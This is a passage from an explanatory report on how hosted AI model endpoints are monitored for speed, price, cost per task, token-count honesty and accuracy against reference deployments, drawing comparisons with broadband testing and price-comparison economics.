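With only twenty runs, the five-day figure has a 95% margin of error of about 9% if the run medians are independent and have a standard deviation of 20% of their average. A 5% gap between two endpoints on a workload could therefore easily be chance. More frequent tests would help, but they would cost more. At $1 per million input tokens, sending one 100,000-token prompt to 1,000 endpoints four times a day would cost $400 a day. The FCC's programme had a similar problem with data caps and reduced its test frequency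 in 2020.

Averaging speeds also overstates the speed of erratic endpoints. If an endpoint runs at 50 tokens per second in one run and 150 in the next, its average speed is 100. But a 1,000-token reply takes 20 seconds in the first run and 6.7 in the second, an average of 13.3 seconds, which corresponds to 75 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis also publishes end-to-end time, which is what customers experience and the better measure for anyone with a deadline. Its method has no equivalent of the FCC's 80/80 speed, which would distinguish a steady endpoint from an erratic one with the same average.

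### A worked example

Suppose an endpoint receives a request, sends nothing for 2 seconds, and then streams 1,000 tokens over the next 10 seconds. Its speed is 1,000 / 10 = 100 tokens per second if we exclude the wait, or 1,000 / 12 ≈ 83 if we include it, as version 3 does.

The FCC's programme excluded the warm-up because it wanted to know the capacity of the line. By that logic, 100 is the right answer. But a customer who needs the whole reply before doing anything else waits 12 seconds, and 83 describes that wait. The choice can change which endpoint comes first:

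| Endpoint | Wait | Speed excluding the wait | Speed including it, 1,000-token reply | Speed including it, 10,000-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 seconds | 100 | 83 | 98 |
| B | 8 seconds | 200 | 77 | 172 |
| C | 2 seconds | 1,000 | 333 | 833 |

Endpoint B streams twice as fast as A and finishes a long reply much sooner, but its long wait makes it slower for a short one. Endpoint C is ten times as fast as A by the first definition, but only four times as fast by the second for a 1,000-token reply. Including the wait lowers the measured speed of the fastest endpoints most, because the wait is a larger share of their total time. It also makes the result depend on the length of the reply, so "83 tokens per second" is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how long the reply was.

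Now suppose one request fails because of a server error. Artificial Analysis gives it a speed of 0. What happens next depends on the number of requests for that workload in the run, which the published method doesn't specify. Assume that every successful request runs at 83.3 tokens per second, over 20 runs:

| Requests per run | Median of the run with the failure | Five-day average for the workload |
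|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 79.2 |
| 2 | 41.7 | 81.2 |
| 3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

If the other three workloads also run at 83.3, the headline speed falls to 82.3 in the first case and doesn't change in the third. With three requests per run, the median doesn't reflect a single failure.

The number of requests per run matters more when failures are common. If 10% of requests fail at random, an endpoint tested with one request per run loses 10% of its measured speed. With three per run, the median is zero only when at least two fail, which happens 2.8% of the time, so the loss is about 3%. With nine per run, the loss is less than a tenth of a percent. An outage that breaks every request in a run always counts in full. The headline speed therefore reflects long outages but mostly hides scattered errors, which a buyer has to look for in the endpoint's error rate.

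If a multi-turn session breaks off, the speed calculation instead uses the answered requests, and gives a zero only if the endpoint answered none. A session that fails on its sixteenth request can therefore still have a good speed, even though the error rate counts it as a failure.

A request that gets no reply has no speed to measure, so the monitor's operators chose to record zero as a penalty. This is reasonable for a customer with no alternative. It is too harsh for a customer whose software retries immediately and succeeds, and rather lenient for one who waited ten minutes before a timeout.

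### What else moves the figures

Measured speed depends partly on the prompts. Many providers use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all together. The main model accepts most of the drafted tokens in routine code, which is easy to predict, but rejects more of them in unusual prose, which slows the reply. A monitor that always requests the same kind of text therefore measures speed only for that kind. For this reason, Artificial Analysis replaced its prompts with more varied ones in March 2026. It now draws a new selection for each run, which makes the results more representative but noisier, since some runs get easier text than others.

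An endpoint has to process the whole prompt before it can write anything, so a 100,000-token document usually means a longer wait than a short question. If an endpoint can't accept such a long prompt, Artificial Analysis averages the speeds from the workloads it did measure, which can make the endpoint's headline speed higher. For example, an endpoint with speeds of 100, 90 and 50 on the three input lengths and 80 on the agentic task would get a headline speed of 80. An otherwise identical endpoint that can't take the longest prompt would get 90.

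*Reasoning tokens.* Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some providers hide it. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 tokens in the worked example are hidden reasoning, and that the customer sees the first text after 10 seconds and the last text after 12. A monitor that divided all 1,000 tokens by the 2 seconds during which text appeared would wrongly report 500 tokens per second. One that divided the 200 visible tokens by the full 12 seconds would report 17. Version 3 counts all the tokens and all the time, so the result is 83 whether or not the provider shows the reasoning.

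The time to first token still depends on whether the provider shows the model's reasoning. It is 2 seconds if the reasoning is visible and 10 if it isn't. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports the time to first *answer* token, which is 10 seconds in both cases. Neither figure measures whether the model reasoned as much as it should have. An endpoint that cuts the reasoning short answers sooner and scores better on every measure of waiting time, so the speed of gpt-oss-120b at a given provider needs to be read alongside its accuracy.

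Until November 2026, Artificial Analysis counted tokens with a single tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), so a token meant the same amount of text for every model. It now uses the count that each provider's API reports, where there is one. If a model's own tokenizer splits a reply into 1,200 tokens where the shared one found 1,000, the measured speed of a 12-second reply rises from 83 to 100 tokens per second, although the text arrives no sooner. This makes comparisons between models less reliable, but it mostly doesn't affect comparisons between providers of the same model, because the model's tokenizer is the same everywhere. The new method includes hidden reasoning, which the monitor can't count from the text, but it relies on the provider for the token count, one of the two numbers used to calculate speed.

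*Caching.* An agent usually resends the whole conversation with each request. A provider with a prompt cache stores its earlier work on that text and can process only the new part, which shortens the wait. Artificial Analysis includes this speedup in its measurements and reports the share of cacheable input tokens that came from the cache, again according to the provider. People who run agents will get much the same benefit, but people who send unrelated questions will not. If the monitor reused a few fixed prompts for its single requests, caching could make an endpoint look faster than it is on new prompts, so a large pool of prompts helps here as well.

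*Location.* The FCC's programme had thousands of test devices and, outside the providers' own networks, servers in about ten cities. Each device used the server with the shortest round trip. Artificial Analysis tests every endpoint from one region in the central United States. The FCC puts the delay from distance at about 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km, so testing a provider 8,000 km away adds at least 80 milliseconds per round trip. This hardly matters for a reply that takes 12 seconds, but it would raise a time to first token of 0.2 seconds by 40%. For a customer near that provider, endpoints in the central United States would have the added delay instead. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its location may help some providers and hurt others, and is considering adding more locations.

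Faults outside the network being tested have also distorted broadband tests. *Measuring Internet Speed* reports that in 2013 a bottleneck in one company's network cut some of Measurement Lab's speed readings by as much as 90%. Home internet providers did not cause the slowdown. The FCC's programme, which had been using Measurement Lab's servers, added servers on another network so that it could tell whether a slow reading came from the home connection or from the route to the server. A monitor of AI services with only one vantage point can't make that check.

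Artificial Analysis publishes a speed for each model as well as for each endpoint. The model's speed is normally that of its creator's own service. For an open-weight model, that may be much slower than the fastest service available.

### When the definition changes

Anyone who plots the speed of an endpoint over 2026 will meet two breaks. On 2 March, Artificial Analysis changed its prompts and moved its default figure from inputs of 1,000 tokens to inputs of 10,000. On 3 November it changed nearly everything else:

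| | Before 3 November 2026 | Version 3.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline speed | Median for 10,000-token inputs | Average of four workloads |
| Period covered | 72 hours | Five days |
| Wait for the first token | Excluded | Included |
| Token count | One tokenizer for all models | Reported by the provider |
| Frequency | Every three hours | Every six hours |

The measured speed of the endpoint in the worked example would have dropped from 100 to 83 tokens per second between October and November because the new definition includes the wait, even though the service hadn't changed. No single conversion factor can make the figures from before and after the change comparable, because the size of the drop depends on how fast the endpoint streams. With a 2-second wait and a 1,000-token reply, the new definition lowers the measured speed by 9% for an endpoint that streams at 50 tokens per second and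 by 67% for one that streams at 1,000.

Long-running measurements can't avoid such changes. In 2011 some cable companies let customers exceed their normal speed for short periods, so the FCC's programme ran 30-second tests to find the speed that a line could sustain. When the boosts fell out of use, it cut the tests to ten seconds to save data. Over the years it also increased the number of simultaneous connections in each test from three to eight. The FCC published its raw data, so researchers can recalculate old results when only the arithmetic has changed, but they can't use a test with three connections to calculate the speed that eight would have reached.

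The November revision contains changes of both types. Artificial Analysis could use the original timings to recalculate old speeds with the wait included. It can't use them to work out how an endpoint would have handled last spring's traffic under today's load, or an agentic task it never sent. For those changes, it would have to run the old and new tests side by side for a few weeks and calculate a separate adjustment for each endpoint.

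## Tracking what a service costs

Posted prices are the easiest thing to monitor about a hosted AI service, because anyone can read them without sending a request. The effect of a public price comparison on a market is harder to predict. Comparison made products cheaper in some markets but helped sellers keep prices up in others. A price per million tokens is also hard to convert into the cost of a piece of work.

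### Markets where comparison lowered prices

Early online shops made prices easier to compare, which let economists study the effect. *Frictionless Commerce?* (Brynjolfsson and Smith, 2000) analyzed more than 8,500 prices for books and CDs, collected over 15 months from 41 online and conventional retailers. Online prices were 9% to 16% lower, depending on whether taxes, shipping and the cost of shopping were included. This doesn't prove that easier comparison lowered prices, because online retailers may have had lower costs.

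Life insurance provides better evidence of cause and effect. Around 1996, several websites began to offer instant quotes for term life insurance, which pays out if the holder dies within a fixed period. Visitors could compare dozens of companies, but they still bought the policy offline. Brown and Goolsbee (2002), in *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?*, matched records of policies sold between 1992 and 1997 to survey data on internet use by age, state, occupation and income. Prices fell faster for groups whose internet use grew faster. According to Chicago Booth's *Life Insurance in the Information Age*, rising internet use cut term life prices by 8% to 15% between 1995 and 1997, about three quarters of the total decline, and saved buyers $115 million to $215 million a year.

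Two further results make it unlikely that internet users would have gotten better deals anyway. Internet use had no such effect before the comparison sites opened, and it had none on whole life insurance, which the sites didn't cover. Brown and Goolsbee also found that the spread of prices widened at first and narrowed only as more people went online. This fits a standard theory of search, in which some sellers cut prices to win the few customers who compare, while others keep charging everyone else more. So a wide spread of prices in a young market doesn't mean that comparison has failed.

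Price-history trackers make a different comparison. CamelCamelCamel, for example, charts the past prices of products on Amazon, so a shopper can check whether a "sale" price is any lower than last month's. (Many shopping sites earn commissions from sellers, which gives them a stake in what people buy.)

### Sellers who make prices hard to compare

Sellers can respond to a price ranking. *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009) studied Pricewatch, a site that listed computer parts from cheapest to most expensive. Ellison and Ellison recorded its prices every hour for a year and obtained sales and cost data from a company that ran several of the listed shops. For the lowest-quality memory modules, they estimated a price elasticity of −20 or more, meaning that a 1% price rise would reduce a shop's sales by about 20%.

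When customers are that sensitive to price, a simple pricing rule predicts margins of 3% to 6%, but the company's average markup on memory modules was about 12%. Ellison and Ellison attribute the difference to obfuscation, meaning practices that make offers harder to compare or reduce the damage to the seller when customers do compare them.

The crudest method used shipping fees. Pricewatch originally ranked offers by item price alone, so shops would list a memory module at $1 and add a $40 "shipping and handling" fee at checkout. Pricewatch then required every shop to offer ground shipping for no more than $11. One company then stated that orders with standard shipping got lower priority for packing and might take two weeks to arrive. Pricewatch eventually required shops to supply their shipping charges and ranked offers by the total. Ellison and Ellison thought this was working, except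 for customers who wanted faster delivery and still had to look up its price shop by shop.

Other shops lowered the quality of the listed product. They advertised a basic module with no warranty and a 20% fee on returns, then steered visitors to a better one with a higher markup. The cheap listing increased sales of the better modules. In the processor category, every offer on the first few pages came without a cooling fan.

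A provider of AI models can post a low price per token and bill for more tokens. It can also serve a heavily quantized model under the usual name, and the buyer can't see that anything is missing.

### Markets where published prices helped sellers

In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to strengthen competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that prices of the published grades rose by 15% to 20% within a year. They could not explain the rise by higher costs or demand, and concluded that publication had helped the firms coordinate. Buyers had been negotiating private discounts, and publication let every producer see what its rivals were offering.

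Chile required petrol stations to post their prices on a government website. Luco (2019) found in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* that stations' margins rose by roughly a tenth on average, and by less in places where drivers searched more. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change to a federal office, which passes the data to consumer apps. Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth found that fuel prices rose as a result, but Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter found in *Whom to Inform about Prices?* that margins fell.

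A simple calculation shows why sellers can benefit from seeing each other's prices. Suppose *n* sellers keep prices high and split the profit equally. One of them quietly undercuts the others and takes the whole market for *T* days until they notice. A price war then wipes out everyone's profit for *D* days. The undercutter gains *n* − 1 extra shares of the profit on each of the *T* days and loses one share on each of the *D* days, so undercutting pays if

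(*n* − 1) × *T* > *D*

If four sellers take 30 days to notice a discount, only a price war longer than 90 days would deter a seller from offering one. If they notice within a day, a three-day price war is enough. With 24 sellers who notice within a day, the price war must last 23 days. The calculation assumes that one seller could serve the whole market, which is unlikely for concrete or AI models, but it shows why the number of sellers and the speed of detection both matter.

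It also leaves out the buyers. If a published price cut brings in many new customers, undercutting becomes more attractive. The effect of publication therefore depends largely on whether buyers or sellers learn more from it. People comparing life insurance learned much that brokers already knew, whereas Danish concrete producers learned their rivals' secret discounts. Publication is more likely to lower prices when there are many sellers, new ones can enter easily, and buyers use the information to switch.

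### Why a price per million tokens isn't the price of a job

A cheap token is only a bargain if the job doesn't take too many of them. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, calculate the expected charge for a request as

(*n*_in − *n*_cached) × *p*_in + *n*_cached × *p*_cached + *n*_out × *p*_out

where each *n* is a number of tokens and each *p* is a price per token. Input tokens include those read from the cache, and output tokens include the model's reasoning. A list of prices per million tokens supplies the three prices and none of the quantities.

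Token counts differ between models because tokenizers differ and some models reason or answer at greater length. Customers pay for the reasoning even when the provider hides it. Agents keep resending the same text, so their bills also depend heavily on the discount for cached text and how often it applies.

Suppose a company can choose between two models for a task in which an agent reads a set of documents several times. Model A's input and output prices are half of Model B's:

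| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price of new input, per million tokens | $1 | $2 |
| Price of cached input, per million tokens | $1 (no discount) | $0.20 |
| Price of output, per million tokens | $4 | $8 |
| New input tokens | 24,000 | 20,000 |
| Repeated input tokens | 96,000 | 80,000 |
| Output tokens, including reasoning | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| **Cost of the task** | **$0.28** | **$0.12** |

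Model A costs more than twice as much as Model B, mostly because its output is longer. If it produced only 8,000 tokens, the task would cost $0.15, which is still more than with Model B. If it also had a 90% discount on cached input, the cost would fall to $0.066. With Model B's tokenizer as well, the cost would be $0.06, half of Model B's, as expected from the price list.

Real differences can be larger. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a 2025 news article about Artificial Analysis' testing budget, compares two OpenAI models on the same seven benchmarks. The reasoning model o1 produced more than 44 million tokens and cost $2,767 to test, while GPT-4o, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, produced 5.5 million and cost $109. Testing o1 cost about 25 times as much because it produced eight times as many tokens, at about three times the price per token.

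The gap between token prices and task costs also appears within a single model. Across the endpoints of GLM-5.3, the price per million tokens varied 21-fold, but the cost per task varied 77-fold. Every endpoint supposedly had the same weights and tokenizer, so differences in caching, reply length and how the providers ran the model must explain much of the additional spread.

### From blended prices to cost per task

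At first, monitors averaged the separate input and output prices. For a long time, Artificial Analysis's standard figure was a "blended" price that gave input three times the weight of output. In the example above, the blended price is $1.75 per million tokens for Model A and $3.50 for Model B.

The blended price is right for Model A because that model uses three input tokens for every output token and has no cache discount. Its 160,000 tokens at $1.75 per million cost $0.28. For Model B, the same method gives $0.38, about three times the true cost, because it leaves out the cache discount and gives output far too much weight. No fixed set of weights can work for both models. The blended price suited short chatbot exchanges reasonably well but became less useful as models began to reason at length and agents began to resend long conversations.

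By July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* had "Cost per Task" as one of its three headline charts, alongside intelligence and speed. The company runs each model on its Intelligence Index, a set of nine evaluations that includes coding, science questions and office work, and calculates the weighted average cost per task in dollars. It still publishes prices per million tokens. Like Pricewatch's decision to rank offers by total price, the change prevents a provider from improving its position by charging less per token but using more tokens.

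Artificial Analysis calculates costs by combining token counts from these evaluations with live measurements of each model's cache hit rate, rather than the rate on the day of the test. A failing cache can raise costs as much as a price increase. If none of Model B's repeated input came from the cache, its task would cost $0.26 instead of $0.12, and a tracker that recorded only posted prices would miss the increase.

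A model that gives up early can have a low cost per task, so readers should consider the figure alongside accuracy. Suppose Model A completes 60% of its tasks and Model B completes 90%. If failures are worthless, each completed task costs $0.47 with Model A and $0.13 with Model B. Cost per task also depends on the choice of tasks. Reasoning models write far more when answering hard science questions than when translating an email, so a company that mostly translates emails should measure the cost of its own work.

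Neither measure includes every fee. In late 2025 OpenRouter charged a 5.5% fee when customers bought credits, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). OpenRouter had also only recently begun to report cache prices, so estimates of what an agent's work cost in earlier years can't include them.

### The seller counts the tokens

A provider's own software counts the tokens, and often nobody else can check the count, whereas inspectors can test a petrol pump with a measuring can. Artificial Analysis relies on providers' counts. This makes sense for calculating the cost of a task, because customers pay for the tokens on the bill, whether or not the model generated them. But a provider that reports 25% more tokens than it generated will also appear 25% faster.

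Providers have an incentive to overcount tokens even when the customer can read the whole reply, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus". The model may have generated two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could claim it generated four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much.

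Competition can make this worse. A dishonest provider could set its token price 20% below an honest rival's and report 25% more tokens than it used. It would earn the same amount per reply (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and attract more customers with its lower list price. It would place above its rival in a ranking by token price, but equal to it in a ranking by cost per task, as long as it billed the monitor the same way it billed other customers.

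Artola Velasco and colleagues also asked whether a provider could still overcharge if it had to disclose how likely the model was to choose each token, so that customers could dispute an implausible split of the text into tokens. Finding the longest plausible split is computationally intractable in general, but a simple shortcut found profitable ones. With a small Llama model at a high randomness setting, a provider could overcharge by up to 11.2%, 1.8% or 0.28%, depending on how strictly the model excluded unlikely tokens. The study doesn't show that any provider does this.

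They propose charging by the character. They prove that if a reply's price is the sum of its tokens' prices, and the provider can't gain by misreporting how the text was split into tokens, then the price must depend only on the characters in the text. A provider that charges $10 per million tokens and averages four characters per token could charge $2.50 per million characters and earn the same on average. It would earn less on text that takes many tokens per character, so its profit would vary from reply to reply. Customers could count the characters themselves and more easily compare prices between models with different tokenizers. But charging by the character wouldn't help with text that the customer never sees, or stop a provider from making replies longer.

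### Checking the count from outside

If providers keep charging by the token, an auditor can test whether their counts are too high on average. In the method of Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, the auditor sends a request and uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens it would normally take to write the reply. The excess, *E*, is the reported count minus this estimate. The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1, and after each reply multiplies it by

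1 + *λE*

where *λ* sets how strongly each reply counts. The score works like the winnings of a gambler who keeps betting that the provider overcounts. If the provider is honest, the bets are fair, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the provider overcounts, the score tends to grow. With *λ* = 0.05 and an excess of exactly one token per reply, it passes 20 after 62 replies. In experiments with several patterns of misreporting, the auditor detected a dishonest provider within about 70 replies.

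This test would take little extra computation for a monitor that runs a reference deployment of an open-weight model, since it already has the probabilities. For a closed model, the auditor would need the creator to grant access. The test also requires the full text, so it can't check hidden reasoning.

Hidden reasoning is the larger problem because it often makes up most of the bill. In *CoIn*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that the provider commit cryptographically to the hidden tokens, so that an auditor can check their number without reading all of them. A second check tests whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer, to catch filler. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked three recent auditing methods, including CoIn. They inflated the count by an average of 1,469% without CoIn detecting it, so a customer would have paid for nearly 16 times the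 real number of tokens. The weakness is that the provider supplies the evidence. *Token Inflation* concludes that a reliable check would have to tie the count to independently verifiable evidence of the computation itself.

A provider can also inflate the bill without miscounting, by making the model write more. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in laboratory tests that a provider could make replies more than ten times as long while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. They also devised a check in which an auditor asks the same question twice, once unchanged and once with an added instruction that encourages a longer reply. The instruction usually adds a lot of text, but adds much less if the provider is already stretching its replies.

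When Chen and colleagues tried this on 15 services that offer OpenAI's models, they flagged seven. They stress that a flag doesn't prove manipulation, and the detailed results support their caution. All seven were among the eleven services that offered newer models, and six of them scored exactly at the threshold. None of the four services that offered the older gpt-4o-mini were flagged. The researchers had set the threshold using small open-weight models, so some newer OpenAI models may simply respond less to the added instruction. But two services that both advertised gpt-5.6-luna scored 3 and 0, which is harder to explain by the model alone. Running the same test on OpenAI's own endpoints would help to distinguish manipulation from differences between models.

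For an open-weight model, a monitor can more simply compare how many tokens an endpoint and a reference deployment use per task. Artificial Analysis used this comparison to find some gpt-oss-120b endpoints that produced too little reasoning, and it would also reveal endpoints that produce too much text.

Gateways (services that resell access to many companies' models through one account) add another layer of billing. Lin and colleagues counted tokens for 10 commercial gateways, compared their counts with those in the gateways' consoles, and checked the charges against published prices. They found inaccurate billing and departures from the announced prices. Chen and colleagues put the deviations found in that audit at up to 62.8%. Some of these errors may be unintentional, since a gateway that fails to pass on a cache discount will overcharge even if its token counts are accurate.

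Services that sell agents' finished work may be even harder to check. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns of "call inflation", in which a provider bills for unnecessary model or tool calls that the customer can't see.

### Will price tracking lower AI prices or raise them?

Publishing prices probably has different effects for open-weight and closed models. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies serving models through OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. Fourteen open-weight models had at least ten providers each, and entry is easy. Weighted by usage, prices changed in 10.5% of weekly observations for open-weight models and 0.9% for closed ones. The open-weight market looks much more like the markets for life insurance or computer memory than the one for Danish concrete. With so many sellers, there is a more serious risk that they will make prices hard to compare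 than that they will collude.

The market for closed models is more like the market for concrete. Most closed models have a single provider, and the number of companies creating them stayed at ten from April to December 2025. New competitors need enormous amounts of computing power and expertise. Creators usually keep a model at its launch price for its whole life and price its successor similarly. Stable, public prices among a few sellers are consistent with successful coordination, but also with companies selling different products and facing no rival sellers of the same model. The leading model typically lost its position within a few months, which makes any understanding about prices harder to maintain. These companies could also read each other's list prices long before monitors collected them, so monitors give them little new information.

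Prices have fallen sharply in both groups. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of capabilities that were state of the art in 2023 has dropped by a factor of about 1,000. This is weak evidence that tracking lowers prices, because chips, software and models all improved over the same period.

Buyers of AI models also respond less to price than Pricewatch's customers did. Demirer and colleagues preliminarily estimate that the short-run elasticity for a given model and provider is just above one in size, compared with 20 or more for cheap memory modules. OpenRouter's default routing rule, which divides requests in proportion to 1/price², may contribute to the weaker response. Under this rule, a provider with a share *s* of the traffic faces an elasticity of −2(1 − *s*), so even a very small provider loses only about 2% of its requests when it raises its price by 1%.

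Under the rule, a large provider can increase its revenue by raising its price. Take three providers that charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens, where the cheapest gets 73% of requests. If it raises its price to $1.10, its share falls to 70% and its revenue rises 4%. Assuming the others don't react and all three stay eligible, its revenue keeps rising until it charges about $1.66. Customers who tell the router always to choose the cheapest acceptable provider would put more downward pressure on prices, but they would also give providers a stronger reason to cut quality.

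The cost per task is fairly safe to publish. Each provider already knows how many tokens its service uses, while most buyers don't, so buyers learn more from it than sellers do. It would be riskier for a monitor to collect the discounts that large customers negotiate in private and publish them by provider. That would repeat the Danish experiment, and might have the same result among the few companies that make closed models.

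## Checking which model an endpoint serves and whether it has changed

A monitor can tell from the replies alone whether a service is up and how fast it is, but not which model produced them. SamKnows could compare a measured 92 megabits per second with an advertised 100, but there is no unit for measuring whether a model is GLM-5.3. The closest older practice is probably the laboratory testing of goods such as petrol, except that a monitor can't examine the model directly as a chemist can examine petrol.

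The monitor has to compare the endpoint with either a trusted copy of the model or the same endpoint at an earlier date. Comparing it with a trusted copy shows whether the endpoint works as well as it should. Comparing it with its own past shows only whether it has changed, so an endpoint that was faulty from the start can pass for years.

Whether an endpoint has changed also depends on what counts as "the same model". *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) treats two services as the same only if they would give the same distribution of replies to every prompt. By that standard, Parasail was selling a different service after it moved to another hardware supplier. Artificial Analysis applies a looser standard, checking whether an endpoint gets as many answers right as a genuine copy does. That is usually enough for a company that summarises complaints,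 but not for a scientist who wants to repeat an experiment.

All the methods below assume that a provider handles a test like any other request.

### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) covers 103 endpoints for six open-weight models. The reference deployment for each model uses the official weights at the precision the creator recommends, and the company publishes its settings. The reference and every endpoint take the same three tests:

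| Test | What the model has to do | Questions | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-500 | Call outside tools correctly | 500 | 3 |
| HLE-250 | Answer very hard academic questions | 250 | 10 |
| AA-LCR-25 | Reason across documents totalling about 100,000 tokens | 25 | 25 |

Each test is sensitive to different faults. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, endpoints may fail the first because they mishandle the format of tool calls, the second because they cut off or limit the model's reasoning, and the third because they shorten the input. The index is the average of the endpoint's three scores, each as a percentage of the reference's score:

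(*T*/*T*₀ + *R*/*R*₀ + *L*/*L*₀) / 3 × 100

Here *T*, *R* and *L* are the endpoint's scores on tools, reasoning and long documents, and the zeros mark the reference's scores. The company estimates the uncertainty of each score from how much it varies between repeats, adds the reference's uncertainty, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the index. An endpoint counts as below the reference only if the whole interval is under 100.

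One GLM-5.3 endpoint cuts replies off at 16,384 tokens. It answered 7.6% of the reasoning questions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the reference, so its percentage on that test is 7.6 / 63.6 = 11.9%. If it matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be (11.9 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 70.6. The lowest published index for GLM-5.3 is 67.2. If that is this endpoint's index, its percentages on the other two tests average about 95%.

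This endpoint is nearly useless for hard reasoning and close to normal otherwise, but its index of 67 could suggest that it is a third worse at everything. An endpoint that failed every reasoning question would still score 66.7 if it did the rest perfectly.

The average can also hide a fault that matters a great deal to one kind of customer. Two endpoints for the model Muse Spark Open returned certain tool arguments, such as booking IDs, as numbers when the tool expected text. They passed 49.9% and 50.7% of the tool tasks, about 15% fewer than the reference, which passed 59.1%. Yet both had an index of at least 93.4. One of Artificial Analysis's charts of price and speed shows only endpoints with an index of at least 90, so it would include both, although either would be a poor choice for a travel company building a booking agent.

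### What the index found

Twenty-four of the 103 endpoints fell below the reference:

| Model | Endpoints | Below the reference | Lowest and highest index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22 | 0 | 97.5 to 101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2 to 99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6 to 104.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2 to 104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0 to 101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4 to 99.9 |

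Chance can't explain this. If all 103 endpoints were perfect copies, each would have a 2.5% chance of falling below the reference, so we would expect only two or three to do so.

Output caps lowered scores the most. Two GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints stopped replies at about 32,000 tokens, and about half of their answers to the reasoning questions hit the cap before the model reached a conclusion. These endpoints scored 22.3% and 28.5%, against 55.4% for the reference. Fixed time limits and streams that ended early also removed the longest answers. On one GLM-5.3 endpoint, the model got stuck in repetitive loops that used up its output allowance.

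Two other endpoints produced about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than the reference, without cutting anything off, and scored about 48.5% on the same questions. An endpoint with only this fault would have an index of about 96, which is barely distinguishable from that of a perfect copy.

Faults in tool calls were more varied. One GLM-5.3 endpoint forced arguments into a fixed order and dropped some of them, another corrupted parameter names, and a third returned structured data as plain text. Artificial Analysis reported that in the index's first edition, in August, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints passed 22% of the tool tasks, compared with 37% for the reference. In these cases the model may have chosen the right action before the software around it garbled the instruction.

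Quantization did little harm. The reference for GLM-5.3 Flash stores each of the model's numbers in 8 bits. All three 4-bit endpoints scored between 97.2 and 104.2, statistically in line with the reference. A 4-bit endpoint for Muse Spark Open was also in line with its reference, which uses 16 bits. In Artificial Analysis' comparison of GLM-5.3 providers, Supernova's two 4-bit endpoints both reached 99%. These are only three tests of a few endpoints, and a careless 4-bit version could still do badly. But a customer who tells a router to avoid quantized endpoints will exclude some good services and keep the ones with output caps.

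### How far to trust the reference

A score above 100 may be luck, or the provider may have configured the model better than Artificial Analysis did. Artificial Analysis ran Muse Spark Open on a development version of the serving software, with a fix to the part that reads tool calls. A provider that installed the ordinary version might well have scored lower without any bad intent.

The GLM-5.3 results are also odd because the sixteen endpoints in line with the reference all scored below 100, with the best at 99.3. If only chance separated them from the reference, about half should have scored above 100. Either the reference run scored slightly high by chance, which would lower every endpoint's percentage, or every provider performs a point or more worse than the reference. Repeating the reference run would help show which.

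"In line with the reference" also covers some real losses. The average margin of error on the index is 4.3 points either way. With that margin, the test would flag an endpoint whose true accuracy is 90% almost every time, but one at 97% only about a quarter of the time. Version 1.1 narrowed the margin from 5.5 points, mainly by asking each long-document question 25 times, up from 10. The extra repeats can't make up for having only 25 such questions. (Artificial Analysis also corrected the answers to two of them, so older scores on that test aren't comparable.)

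Artificial Analysis measured these results between 8 October and 4 November, and cost limits how often it can repeat them. The long-document test alone sends each endpoint 625 prompts of about 100,000 tokens, a total of 62.5 million tokens. At $1 per million input tokens, the input costs $62.50 per endpoint and about $6,400 for all 103. An endpoint that changed its settings on 5 November could therefore keep its old score for weeks.

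### When the model's creator does the checking

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, tests other companies' copies of them. Its K2 Vendor Verifier first tested tool calls because, according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), performance varied between providers and users had no easy way to check it. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the software sends a provider a fixed set of conversations and compares the provider's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service.

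One of its measures, F1, combines two rates. Suppose Moonshot's service calls a tool in 1,000 conversations and a provider's copy does so in 900, of which 810 are the same ones. The copy was right in 90% of its calls and found 81% of the calls it should have made. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates:

2 × 0.90 × 0.81 / (0.90 + 0.81) = 0.85

Even a perfect copy would score below 1 if the model's choices vary between attempts, so the sensible baseline is the score Moonshot's service gets when compared with itself.

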